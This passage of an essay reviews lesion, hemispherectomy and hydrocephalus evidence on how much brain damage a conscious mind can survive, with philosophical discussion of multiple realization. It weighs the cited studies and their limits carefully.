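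A more serious problem is that R's brain may have compensated for the damage. He had lived with it for about three decades, and nobody ran these tests on him in the first days after the infection. His case is strong evidence that a person can be self-aware with almost no insula or anterior cingulate, but weaker evidence that these areas contribute nothing to self-awareness in a healthy brain. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues reported a similar result for the emotional side of pain in a patient with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala (*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, 2015).

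Damage to neighbouring tissue can also change the outcome. When a lesion of the anterior cingulate extends into the supplementary motor area, which helps start movements, patients can develop akinetic mutism, in which they are awake but hardly move or speak. R's supplementary motor area was intact, at least on the left.

### Small lesions that cause coma

R lost far more tissue than many people who never wake up after a small lesion in the upper brainstem. To locate the vulnerable spot, researchers outline each patient's lesion on a brain scan, fit the outlines to a standard brain and look for places where comatose patients have damage and other patients do not.

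Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, studied nine comatose patients with lesions in the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem. Seven had damage on both sides. Four of the nine had damage only in the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. In the other five, it extended from the upper pons into the midbrain above.

Fischer (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not, and linked coma to damage in a small region in the upper rear part of the pons, towards the side. According to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*, 10 of the 12 coma-causing lesions included this region, compared with 1 of the other 24. The three exceptions do not necessarily mean that the region is unimportant, because lesion outlines are imprecise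 and a scan may miss injured tissue.

Evidence suggests that damage to the thalamus alone, even on both sides, does not cause coma, though doctors have often said it can. In *Thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem* (2018), every patient with coma or stupor (a state in which only strong stimulation rouses a person) had damage that reached the brainstem. Strokes confined to the thalamus had less severe effects.

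Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, searched 15 years of hospital records and found nine patients with thalamic strokes who had become comatose or stuporous. Five woke after doctors reopened the blocked artery, although their thalamic lesions remained. The other four, who all had damage extending into the brainstem, did not recover. Among 500 stroke patients without severely reduced arousal, 22 had strokes confined to the thalamus, and only one of those 22 was sleepy.

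Thalamic damage can still make people less alert. *Frequency, clinical presentation and outcome of vigilance impairment in patients* (2021) reports reduced alertness in 29 of 53 patients with strokes near the middle of the thalamus. Jaakkola and colleagues also point out that they studied arousal, not awareness, so their data would not show whether a patient who stayed awake had lost conscious experience.

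In *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Zhang, White and colleagues analysed 476 stroke patients, 52 of whom were comatose, and concluded that coma requires damage to both the brainstem and the thalamus. Large cortical strokes did not cause coma without damage to both. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Parvizi and Damasio's four patients who had damage only in the pons. Zhang and White's result may arise because the same group of arteries supplies the brainstem and the thalamus, so a stroke severe enough to cause coma will often damage both, whether or not coma requires both injuries. However, four patients is a small sample, and scans from 2003 or earlier could have missed small thalamic lesions.

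Coma after a blow to the head may depend on several small injuries together. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes research in which comatose patients' recovery depended on which combination of sites had tiny bleeds, often in the midbrain, thalamus and pons. It also describes experiments in which researchers cut off the blood supply to part of the brainstem. As the subjects came out of coma, connections between the brainstem's arousal centres and other deep regions grew stronger, so even the arousal system can sometimes compensate for damage.

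The upper brainstem may only keep the cortex awake, without itself producing conscious experience. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, makes a similar point about the thalamus, which carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Shutting down the thalamus would make a person blind, but nobody concludes from this that visual experience happens there.

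Masi argues that lesion evidence does not show that brains produce consciousness. Brains might instead transmit it, much as a prism separates white light into colours without creating the light, a comparison that goes back to William James. A broken prism only stops showing the colours. Lesions alone cannot exclude this idea, but it does not predict which lesion will prevent new memories from forming and which will cause coma, so it adds little to an account of how much damage a mind can survive.

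### The front or the back of the cortex?

Neuroscientists also disagree about which parts of the cortex support conscious experience. One group, including Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and Melanie Boly, emphasizes the back of the cortex, meaning the areas for vision, hearing and touch and the cortex around them. Others, including Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau, defend theories in which the prefrontal cortex is essential. According to some of these theories, a person consciously sees a face only when the prefrontal cortex makes information about the face available for reasoning and speech. According to others, the prefrontal cortex must represent the person as seeing the face.

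Researchers who think consciousness depends on the back of the cortex point to patients who still talk about what they see and feel after surgeons removed large parts of their frontal lobes. They argue that these patients would have lost consciousness if the prefrontal cortex were essential to it. By contrast, damage at the back of the cortex can remove a particular kind of experience. Someone who loses certain visual areas on both sides of the brain may see the world in grey, or stop seeing motion, while the rest of their experience seems normal.

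Defenders of prefrontal theories reply that few removals are complete on both sides. If either prefrontal cortex is enough for consciousness, patients who lost only one would all stay conscious. Operations on both sides usually leave some tissue behind, since surgeons try to spare the rear of the frontal lobes, which controls movement and speech. Even R is not a good test of the theories. His left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the lobe, was intact, and many prefrontal theories give that area an important role.

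Conversation is also a crude test, because a patient might need an image to stay on a screen longer before consciously seeing it, and neither the patient nor the doctor would notice this in daily life. But a modest loss of sensitivity would fit the view that the prefrontal cortex helps with perception, and would not establish that experience is impossible without that region.

The evidence for the back of the cortex has a similar weakness. Damage to a colour area could make the world look grey either because colour experience happens there or because the area sends information that the prefrontal cortex needs. Researchers also cannot remove the whole back of the cortex and ask the patient what they still experience, because a person who could no longer see, hear or understand speech could hardly answer.

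Studies of larger groups of patients have not settled the dispute. Snider, Hsu and colleagues studied 171 Vietnam veterans with penetrating head wounds (*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, 2020). Sixty-four had stayed conscious, 91 had lost consciousness for less than a day and 16 for longer. In 151 of the men, the damage was limited to the cortex and the fibres just beneath it. Larger wounds and wounds on the left were more likely to cause loss of consciousness, but no single location, at the front or the back, was reliably associated with it.

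The link with size looks a little like Lashley's mass action, but it could also arise because a larger wound has more chances to hit something important, or because a projectile that destroys more tissue may shake the brainstem harder. The link with the left side may be partly due to how unconsciousness was measured. Medics counted a man as unconscious if he appeared unconscious and did not respond to spoken commands, and damage to language areas on the left could stop an awake man from understanding the commands.

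Snider and colleagues then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to see which regions normally work with each damaged site. Wounds were more likely to cause loss of consciousness if they hit areas whose activity tends to fall when activity in the upper rear brainstem rises. These areas are spread across the cortex and nearby structures, with slightly more of them towards the back, so the result favours the back slightly at most. The study measured whether soldiers blacked out after a wound, whereas the dispute is mainly about what an awake person experiences. If a frontal wound left a soldier awake but changed what he could consciously see, the study would count it as no loss of consciousness.

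## Life with one cerebral hemisphere

In the largest removals of cortex, surgeons take out a whole hemisphere. Most patients are children with severe epilepsy. Afterwards they are awake and know who they are, and some go to ordinary schools.

### Why surgeons do it

Some children have seizures that drugs can't control and that start in one badly damaged hemisphere. The damage may come from a stroke around the time of birth, from a malformation such as hemimegalencephaly (in which one hemisphere grows too large), or from Rasmussen's encephalitis, a rare disease in which inflammation gradually destroys one side of the brain. The seizures can spread to the healthy hemisphere and disrupt it too, so surgeons isolate the damaged one.

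A hemispherectomy removes the damaged hemisphere. A hemispherotomy leaves most of it in the skull with its blood supply, but cuts the fibres that connect it to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the brainstem. Surgeons now prefer hemispherotomy because it causes fewer complications, according to *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025). In many operations, the surgeon removes large pieces of the hemisphere and disconnects the rest. Neither operation removes the brainstem, so patients keep the arousal system that people in coma after a brainstem stroke have lost.

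About 70 per cent of children stop having seizures after hemispherotomy, as Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) report in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*. Each hemisphere controls the opposite side of the body and receives the opposite half of the visual field, so the operation usually leaves patients with a permanently weak arm and leg and permanent loss of sight to one side.

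Blauwblomme and colleagues studied two boys who had had their right hemispheres surgically disconnected, one at age 14 and the other at age 2. About three years later, both had these losses but could walk, run, eat and draw. The older boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The younger attended an ordinary nursery school and was bilingual. Eight patients had agreed to take part, but the team excluded the other six because they moved too much in the scanner, still had seizures in the disconnected hemisphere, or had behavioural problems that ruled out scanning without sedation. The two boys may therefore have done better than most patients who have this surgery.

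### How much ability survives

Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had a hemispherectomy at an average age of 7.2 years. According to *Hemihydranencephaly* (Pavone, Nigro and colleagues, 2013), the children's cognitive abilities changed little between the tests before and after surgery.

"Little change" after surgery does not mean normal abilities, because many children who need this operation already have serious learning difficulties from the original damage and years of seizures. If a girl has an IQ of 60 before and after surgery, the operation has barely affected the abilities the test measures, but her case does not show that one hemisphere can support typical intelligence. Her damaged hemisphere may have stopped contributing years earlier, and the other may have already taken over what it could. The argument from robustness requires a brain that was healthy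 before the operation, whereas these children's brains were already damaged.

*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) lists IQ scores for 22 people who had a hemispherotomy in Bonn. The scores range from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. Eight people scored below 70, as about 2 per cent of the general population does, and two scored above 85. The mean was 73 both for people whose left hemisphere was disconnected and for those whose right hemisphere was. The list does not include scores from before surgery, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall came from the operation.

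Some people do much better. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes four adults, three without a working right hemisphere and one without a left. They had surgery between the ages of 3 months and 20 years, and all had finished high school. The three with right-sided surgery had an average IQ of 94, compared with 99 in four healthy volunteers. These three patients averaged 100 on verbal tasks but only 84 on perceptual tasks.

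The researchers were mainly interested in social abilities, which many neuroscientists think depend more on the right hemisphere. Participants watched a short animated film during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In healthy viewers, one set of regions responds when characters have thoughts and feelings, and another responds when they are in bodily pain. Activity in regions of the same set tends to rise and fall together. The four patients had both sets in their remaining hemisphere, and the two were as distinct as usual, although their exact locations varied from person to person. None of the four was consistently impaired on tests of social and emotional ability. But they described some trouble in everyday life, such as having few friends or misreading people's expressions, so the tests may not have detected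 a real loss.

Most adults rely more on the left hemisphere to read words and more on the right to recognize faces, so these two abilities are a good test of whether one hemisphere can do what normally takes both. In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and their colleagues reported on people who had lost a hemisphere to surgery in childhood. On average the patients answered more than 80 per cent correctly on both words and faces, and those with only a left hemisphere did about as well as those with only a right. But both groups did worse than people with two hemispheres. One possible explanation is crowding, in which abilities that normally have separate space must share a single hemisphere.

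### Losing a hemisphere as an adult

Adults can lose a hemisphere too. In 2014 a previously healthy Danish man of 39 had a stroke caused by a blockage in the main artery to his right hemisphere. The tissue swelled dangerously and he became deeply unresponsive, so surgeons removed part of his skull to relieve the pressure. The stroke had destroyed nearly all of the hemisphere, though the surgeons left it in place.

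Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) describe him six years later in *Case Report*. He was alert and fluent, walked well despite weakness on his left side, and had gone back to part-time work as a graphic designer. He scored 26 out of 30 on a general cognitive test and 17 out of 18 on a test of planning and self-control. He had more trouble with visual tasks. On a test of recognizing incomplete pictures, he scored 8 out of 20; the normal average is 13, with a standard deviation of 3.

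So a person can stay conscious and hold a job with one hemisphere without having adjusted to it during childhood. But this man lost the hemisphere that matters less for language, and Fisher and colleagues chose to study him because he had recovered well, so we can't estimate from his case how often people do.

The team also compared fMRI scans of his left hemisphere with scans of the left hemispheres of 20 healthy people. Activity in different networks rose and fell together more in his scans than in theirs, by about two standard deviations on average. Kliemann and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2019 in six adults who lost a hemisphere to surgery in childhood. The stronger links between networks may help one hemisphere do more, or they may be a side effect of the damage. Nobody had scanned the man before his stroke, so Fisher and colleagues could not be sure that the links were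 new.

Doctors can also switch off one hemisphere for a few minutes. In the Wada test, they inject an anaesthetic into the artery that supplies one side of the brain, usually to find out which side a patient uses for speech before epilepsy surgery. Colombo and colleagues count this test among the evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. The brain has no time to rewire itself in a few minutes, so wakeful experience seems to survive the loss of a hemisphere through existing redundancy, whereas abilities such as language may need years of plasticity.

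### People born with one hemisphere

In hemihydranencephaly, a fluid-filled sac replaces the cortex of one hemisphere, probably because an artery was blocked before birth. The brainstem and basal ganglia usually survive because other arteries supply them. Pavone and colleagues found only nine clear cases in the medical literature.

One of the nine people was a man who saw doctors about headaches at 36 and learned that he had almost no left hemisphere. He scored normally on a test for aphasia (language loss from brain damage), although his right side was weak and he had poor fine motor control. Three of the nine had no intellectual disability, three had mild or moderate disability, and one had severe disability and epilepsy. The reports on the other two contain no information about intelligence. IQ scores can also change with age. One boy had an IQ of 45 when doctors first described him and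 72 when he was 12.

Pavone and colleagues conclude that one hemisphere attached to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher cognition to develop. The cases with the best outcomes support this, since those people had only one hemisphere. The bad outcomes do not refute it, because the remaining hemisphere may also have been abnormal. In one child with delayed language, scans showed poorly organized fibre tracts on the supposedly healthy side. Nobody knows how common each outcome is, because doctors rarely scan people who feel well and are more likely to publish a surprising case than an ordinary one.

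### Is the disconnected hemisphere conscious?

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere stays alive, with a blood supply and most of its neurons still connected to each other. It gets no signals from the eyes, ears or body (in some patients it may still receive smells), and it cannot control any muscles. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with experiences that have no outside cause and no outward effect. If so, the operation would leave a second mind in the skull, perhaps a dreaming one, and nobody could communicate with it.

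Split-brain surgery raises a similar question but is much easier to study. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, so each hemisphere keeps its links to the thalamus, brainstem, senses and muscles. Researchers can show a picture to one hemisphere and get a response from it, for instance by asking the patient to point with the hand it controls. After a hemispherotomy, they can only measure the isolated tissue and compare it with brains whose state they know more about.

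Colombo and colleagues did this with EEG recordings from ten children in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and the rear part of one in the other three. The team compared recordings made up to a year before surgery with recordings made 7 to 35 months after it. The children were awake each time, and a neurologist removed every stretch of recording that showed epileptic activity.

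After surgery, large slow waves appeared over the isolated cortex, at fewer than two cycles per second. To measure the overall slowing, the team used the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the EEG falls as frequency rises. If $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$, then roughly

$$P(f) = c f^{\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the spectral exponent. When $\beta$ is −1, the power at 10 cycles per second is a tenth of the power at 1 cycle per second. When $\beta$ is −2, it is a hundredth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal, as happens in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

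The exponent over the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. It did not change significantly on the other side, which had also lost its connections to the opposite hemisphere but had kept its input from the thalamus and brainstem. Losing that input therefore probably caused the slowing. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity in the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). But the waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce.

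Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves could plausibly have this effect, because during them many cortical neurons repeatedly stop firing at the same time, which interrupts any complicated exchange between them. But people sometimes have experiences while their EEG is slow. In the three studies the team cites, people woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience only 22 to 50 per cent of the time. In a survey of the deepest stage, the figure was about 70 per cent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can also be awake and conscious with strong slow waves.

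Researchers learned what the spectral exponent indicates by studying people who could describe their experiences at the time or after waking. An isolated hemisphere cannot give such reports, so even if the exponent were perfectly accurate in sleepers, researchers could not check it the same way there.

### A network that stays active

Bauer and colleagues studied the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. They used fMRI to compare 26 people after a hemispherotomy with 24 healthy people, all lying still with no task. For each person, they took the signal from one region of the network, near the midline at the back of the brain, and calculated how closely the signal at every other point in the brain rose and fell with it.

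In isolated hemispheres, activity in this region still rose and fell with activity in the network's frontal region, and the strength of this link did not differ significantly from that in healthy people. In a healthy brain, some areas outside the network also become less active as the network becomes more active, but this opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Scans of two patients before surgery showed one network across both hemispheres. After surgery, each hemisphere had a separate half of the network, although in one patient the frontal link in the isolated half had gone after five months.

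However, the analysis included only 8 of the 26 isolated hemispheres, because the others had too much damage in the relevant regions. With so few, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference from healthy brains.

Blood vessels may also create false links, because fMRI measures blood oxygen and both hemispheres share a circulation. Blauwblomme and colleagues found an apparent connection between the younger boy's isolated hemisphere and his cerebellum, which the surgeon's cuts should have made impossible. It disappeared when they subtracted the signal from a large vein. The boys' isolated hemispheres still had working networks after this correction, so blood flow probably does not fully explain them. Bauer and colleagues subtracted the brain's average signal, which should remove part of the same effect, but they accept that some signal may have leaked between the hemispheres.

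Even if the network does survive, that alone would not show that a person is conscious. Bauer and colleagues call the network's activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it is not sufficient, since the network can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma. Whether it is necessary is less certain, because Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

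The EEG and fMRI results are compatible. EEG detects changes within a fraction of a second, while Bauer and colleagues kept only fMRI fluctuations with cycles longer than about 12 seconds. A healthy person in deep sleep can have slow waves on an EEG and an intact default-mode network on a scan. The weakened opposition between networks also fits a sleep-like state, and Bauer and colleagues take it as a sign that the isolated hemisphere has a low level of consciousness, if it is conscious at all. Together, the findings make ordinary waking experience in the isolated hemisphere unlikely, but dreamlike experience remains possible.

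An attempt to score the level of consciousness directly was less informative. Blauwblomme and colleagues trained a computer program on fMRI scans from 45 adults with severe brain damage to distinguish patients who showed some signs of awareness from those who showed only reflexes. They then applied it to each half of the older boy's brain. The program gave the connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging to the more aware group, and the isolated hemisphere 0.65. The isolated hemisphere scored lower, as expected, but 0.65 doesn't clearly place it in the less aware group, and the program had not been trained on a brain like his.

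Both the Milan and the Bonn teams would like researchers to stimulate the isolated cortex and measure how complex its response is. In other patients, a complex response has been a good sign of consciousness even when the EEG is slow. A simple response would strengthen the case that the isolated hemisphere has no experiences, but this measure too was calibrated on people who could report their experiences.

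If the isolated hemisphere is unconscious, then a large amount of cortex with most of its wiring in place is not enough for experience when it has no input from the brainstem and thalamus. Removing an entire hemisphere would then leave a conscious person, while cutting a comparatively thin layer of fibres would leave an unconscious hemisphere. (The isolated hemispheres were diseased before surgery, so a healthy one might behave differently.)

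### Does language in the right hemisphere show multiple realization?

Philosophers have used this kind of recovery to argue about what minds are. According to the identity theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. One clear case of multiple realization, where different kinds of brain state underlie the same kind of mental state, would make that theory look false.

In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor offered evidence from brain damage. They started from Lashley's claim that different brain areas can do the same job. They admitted that he might have overstated it, but they thought language was a clear example, because it can develop in the right hemisphere after damage to the left. They also cautioned that the example would not be conclusive if the left and right structures shared some neurological property. Their readers often forget this caution, which Aizawa and Gillett quote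 in full in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*.

A girl whose left hemisphere stopped working at birth might grow up to understand the sentence "The dog chased the cat" exactly as well as her brother, who uses his left hemisphere to understand it. Would the two have the same kind of mental state in different kinds of brain structure?

The man who learned at 36 that he had almost no left hemisphere shows that the girl's case is plausible. The scores from Bonn also fit the idea that language can move to the right hemisphere if the damage comes early. Of the twelve people there who had a disconnected left hemisphere and separate scores for verbal and non-verbal ability, nine did better on the verbal part, which would be strange if they had lost their only language areas. The other three all had Rasmussen's encephalitis that began when they were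 5 or 6, by which time language has usually settled on the left. This pattern is what early reorganization would produce, but three people are too few to prove anything, and the non-verbal tests partly measure speed, so other disabilities may have lowered those scores.

In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) argue that it does not, based on evidence from adults who lose language after a stroke. For the first few days, language tasks activate almost nothing in either hemisphere. Over the next six months, areas on the right become active. Later still, the patients who recover best tend to be those whose left hemisphere resumes processing language. Maimon and Hemmo conclude that language that depends on the right hemisphere is not the same ability, because it is usually poor. They also argue that the right-hemisphere network existed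 before the stroke, which only stopped the left hemisphere from suppressing it, so the mechanism is of the same kind before and after.

The first conclusion does not apply to the girl, who understands the sentence as well as her brother does. Adults after a stroke are a poor guide to children who never had a working left hemisphere. The second is weaker than it looks, because a backup can exist before it is needed and still be a different kind of thing, as a hospital's diesel generator is from the power station. To show that the two networks are of one physical kind, Maimon and Hemmo rely on their definition of multiple realization, which requires the structures to have no relevant physical property in common. The brother and sister both use neurons, synapses and the same neurotransmitters, so they do not meet that definition, but it is hard to see how any two human brains could.

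Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a less extreme standard. In a summary of their 2016 book on the subject, Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, give four conditions. Applied to the brother and sister, they come out roughly like this:

1. Psychology puts their two states in the same category. It does, if no psychological test can tell them apart.
2. Neuroscience puts the underlying structures in different categories. This is debatable, because a neuroscientist might describe her language areas as a mirror image of his.
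3. The features that make the structures different are among the features that enable them to do the job. Being on the right side of the head fails this condition, since position alone does not help anyone understand a sentence. A different pattern of connections might pass.
4. The difference is more than ordinary variation between individuals. Two crows do not have different kinds of wing because one has more feathers.

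On this view, someone would have to show that the right hemisphere's circuits process sentences in a physically different way from the left's and still produce the same psychological result. Language moving to the right hemisphere doesn't show this by itself. Polger and Shapiro think many examples of plasticity fail one of these two tests, though they allow that some may pass both.

Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, defends multiple realization by equating it with a form of degeneracy. She cites work by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who scanned patients with damage to areas that healthy people use to name pictures or match words by meaning. The patients did the tasks at normal levels, but with entirely different areas active. Figdor does not count two kidneys that do the same job, because they are duplicates. On a cautious reading, she also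 excludes two people who solve a problem with different mental strategies, since they may not be exercising the same ability.

Figdor would therefore ask whether the girl's language areas are more like a second kidney or a different organ. Neuroscientists distinguish cortical areas by their cell types, connections and responses. If her right-hemisphere areas differ from her brother's left-hemisphere areas in these ways, and both children process the sentence by the same steps, she is a case of multiple realization. Her normal test scores are not enough to establish either condition. Researchers would need to compare the tissue, and how each child processes sentences, in detail.

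Aizawa and Gillett require much less for multiple realization. They count a mental ability as multiply realized whenever different properties of the brain's parts together give people the same ability, and they think this happens constantly. For example, neurons that respond to lines at different angles form a different layout in each monkey's visual cortex, and over months, neurons gain and lose small structures that carry synapses. The brother and sister easily qualify, but two brothers who both use the left hemisphere would probably qualify too, since their circuits also differ in detail. Language moving to the other hemisphere would then be an extreme case of something common. Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists cannot yet trace particular differences in wiring to a particular mental ability, so their evidence is only suggestive.

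In an online exchange about Polger and Shapiro's summary, Aizawa argued that they had concentrated on exotic injuries, which brains were unlikely to have evolved to recover from. He suggested looking at everyday adjustments, such as those in the reflex that keeps vision steady when the head moves, which has to keep working as a child's head grows. Polger and Shapiro replied that multiple realization was supposed to prevent psychology from being reduced to neuroscience, and that nobody had thought this kind of variation could do that. They suspected that the disagreement was partly about words.

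That seems right about the girl, since all of these philosophers could agree about which of her neurons fire and how well she understands the sentence, and still disagree about whether to call it multiple realization. How much a brain can change and still work does not depend on the label. If damage comes early enough, a person can still understand language after a very large change in where the circuits are and probably in how they are arranged. Block and Fodor were right to treat the possibility of machine minds as a separate argument, because the girl's right hemisphere is made of the same kinds of cell as her brother's left.

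## People born with much of the brain missing or compressed

A few people have brain scans that look almost empty, and popular articles often use them as proof that a person can live normally without most of the brain. The articles tend to run together three conditions with very different effects:

- In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull.
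- In cerebellar agenesis, the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure under the back of the brain, never develops.
- In hydranencephaly, fluid takes the place of nearly all the cortex before birth. (People born with one hemisphere have a one-sided form of it.)

### Hydrocephalus and the mathematics student

The brain produces about half a litre of cerebrospinal fluid a day and holds some of it in cavities called ventricles. If the fluid can't drain, the ventricles swell and the tissue around them thins. Surgeons treat this with a shunt, a tube that carries the excess away.

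In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber used the new CT scanners to examine hundreds of people with hydrocephalus. His most famous patient was a student with a first-class degree in mathematics and an IQ of 126. In a 1980 article in *Science* about his work, titled "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Lorber said the student had a layer of brain tissue about a millimetre thick where most people have 4.5 centimetres. He could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150. A normal brain weighs 1.5 kilograms.

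Lorber later published a much larger estimate of the student's brain size. *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (Jackson and Lorber, 1984) put it at 56 per cent of normal volume, according to *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017). At normal density, that is about 840 grams, more than five times Lorber's higher guess. The figure includes some deep structures as well as the hemispheres, so the hemispheres alone had probably shrunk by more.

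A thin layer can contain a lot of tissue because it covers a large area. Treat the inside of the skull as a sphere of radius $R$, lined with tissue of thickness $t$. The volume of tissue is

$$V = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\left[R^3 - (R-t)^3\right].$$

A sphere with a radius of 7 cm, about right for a normal adult, holds roughly 1,440 cubic centimetres. Hydrocephalus in childhood usually enlarges the head, so suppose the patient's radius is 8 cm. A lining 1 cm thick then contains about 710 cubic centimetres, or half the normal volume, while a lining 1 mm thick contains about 80 cubic centimetres, or 6 per cent. The estimate of how much brain remained therefore depends mostly on whether the layer was nearer to a millimetre or a centimetre thick, and the anthropologist John Hawks has pointed out that CT scanners of the 1970s could not accurately measure a layer only a millimetre thick. The online essay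 *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* sets out this and his other criticisms of Lorber.

Even an exact volume would not give the number of neurons. The cell bodies of cortical neurons lie in an outer sheet only a few millimetres thick. The swelling ventricles press first on the white matter beneath it, which is mostly fibres. Hawks thinks such patients may lose a lot of white matter without losing much of the outer sheet. Pressure might also pack the neurons closer together.

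Some brains have expanded again when the pressure fell, which is good evidence that much of the seemingly missing tissue was only squeezed. Nahm and colleagues describe Lorber's results for 54 infants whose brain tissue was at most 10 mm thick. After surgeons fitted shunts, 21 of the infants no longer had any sign of hydrocephalus. One boy's tissue was 3 mm thick at seven weeks old, and he had an IQ of 135 at age ten. Infants' brains are still growing, so new tissue could explain part of this. It could hardly explain an adult case in NeuroLogica Blog's *Man Living with 10% of His Brain?* (2016), in which a slow-growing tumour had pushed a man's brain into the back half of his skull. Within about a week after surgeons removed the tumour, his brain had spread forward again and he was functioning fairly normally.

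But some of Lorber's patients may have lost tissue as well. He found a reduced blood supply in the student's brain, and the student had seizures from the age of 23.

### What Lorber's evidence leaves out

Lorber published IQ scores and some estimates of brain volume in papers of 1983 and 1984, so the claim in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* that he never published his data is wrong. Nahm and colleagues report that the student had gone to doctors at 20 about a hormonal problem, which answers one of Hawks's doubts. Hawks found it hard to believe that a doctor would order a scan just because a student had a large head.

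Nobody counted these patients' neurons, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Forsdyke (2014), in *Long-term memory*, notes that there are no studies of such patients' brain tissue after death. Lorber also didn't test long-term memory directly, although writers often cite his patients in arguments about where memories are stored.

Accounts also disagree on how many such people Lorber found. Forsdyke gives 60 people with fluid in 95 per cent of the skull, half of them (thirty) with above-average IQs. Nahm and colleagues give 16 out of 687 with fluid in more than 90 per cent, half of them (eight) with an IQ of at least 100. Half of the general population also scores above 100, so if the proportion were reliable, extreme hydrocephalus would have no effect on intelligence. That is very hard to believe, because the condition severely disabled many of Lorber's patients. With 16 people, the true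 proportion could easily be a third. Hawks also suspects that Lorber selected remarkable cases because he was looking for them.

### The French civil servant

*Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007), a report from Marseille, revived interest in Lorber's work. It described a 44-year-old man who had come to hospital with a weak left leg. Surgeons had given him a shunt when he was six months old and revised it when he was 14. Scans showed enormous ventricles and a thin rim of brain tissue. He was married with two children and worked as a civil servant.

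A headline in 2016 claimed that he lacked 90 per cent of his brain. Feuillet had told New Scientist that his team had not used software to measure its volume, and that by eye the reduction was "more than" 50 to 75 per cent. Masi instead gives 50 to 75 per cent as the amount that remained. According to NeuroLogica Blog, nearly all of the brain was still there, pressed into a thin rim, but this was also judged by eye from the scan. The published estimates of how much brain he had left therefore range from a tenth to almost all of it, and none is based on a measured volume.

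His IQ was 75, which only about 5 per cent of people score below. So although he had a job and a family despite a badly distorted brain, he is a poor example of a mind that hydrocephalus left untouched. Forsdyke nevertheless counts him and a Brazilian case published in 2012 as confirming Lorber's findings. The journal has since retracted the Brazilian paper, which seems to have described the same Frenchman. A better candidate is a 44-year-old woman with very large ventricles who had an IQ of 98 and knew seven languages. Joseph Masdeu and colleagues reported her case in 2008 and 2009.

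A brain can adapt to pressure that builds up over years, but a sudden blockage can cause brain damage or death. The evidence therefore suggests that a mind can tolerate large changes in the shape of the brain and the position of its parts, provided that the changes are slow and the parts stay connected. It provides little information about how many neurons a person could lose.

### Life without a cerebellum

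The cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass but contains most of its neurons. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published a count in 2009 that put about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons there, or 80 per cent. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, use a more cautious figure of over 50 billion, still more than twice as many as the cortex has.

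In 2014 doctors in Shandong, China, reported on a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked until she was seven. She had always been unsteady on her feet, her speech was slightly slurred, and the doctors found mild intellectual impairment. She was married and had a daughter, and despite her impairments, news reports presented her as someone who had never missed her cerebellum.

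Masi describes people like her as having "only mild or moderate motor deficits or other types of disorders". Fiez and Stoodley call it a "neuromyth" that people born without a cerebellum can have intact movement and thought. In every well-studied case, they found evidence of motor problems such as late walking, and of cognitive problems such as late language, low intelligence or poor results at school.

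Problems caused by damage to the cerebellum are easy to miss. The damage does not paralyse people or take away their language, but it makes movement and speech slower, clumsier and badly timed, and it makes new things harder to learn. A patient can still score in the normal range on many standard tests, partly because psychologists designed those tests with the rest of the brain in mind.

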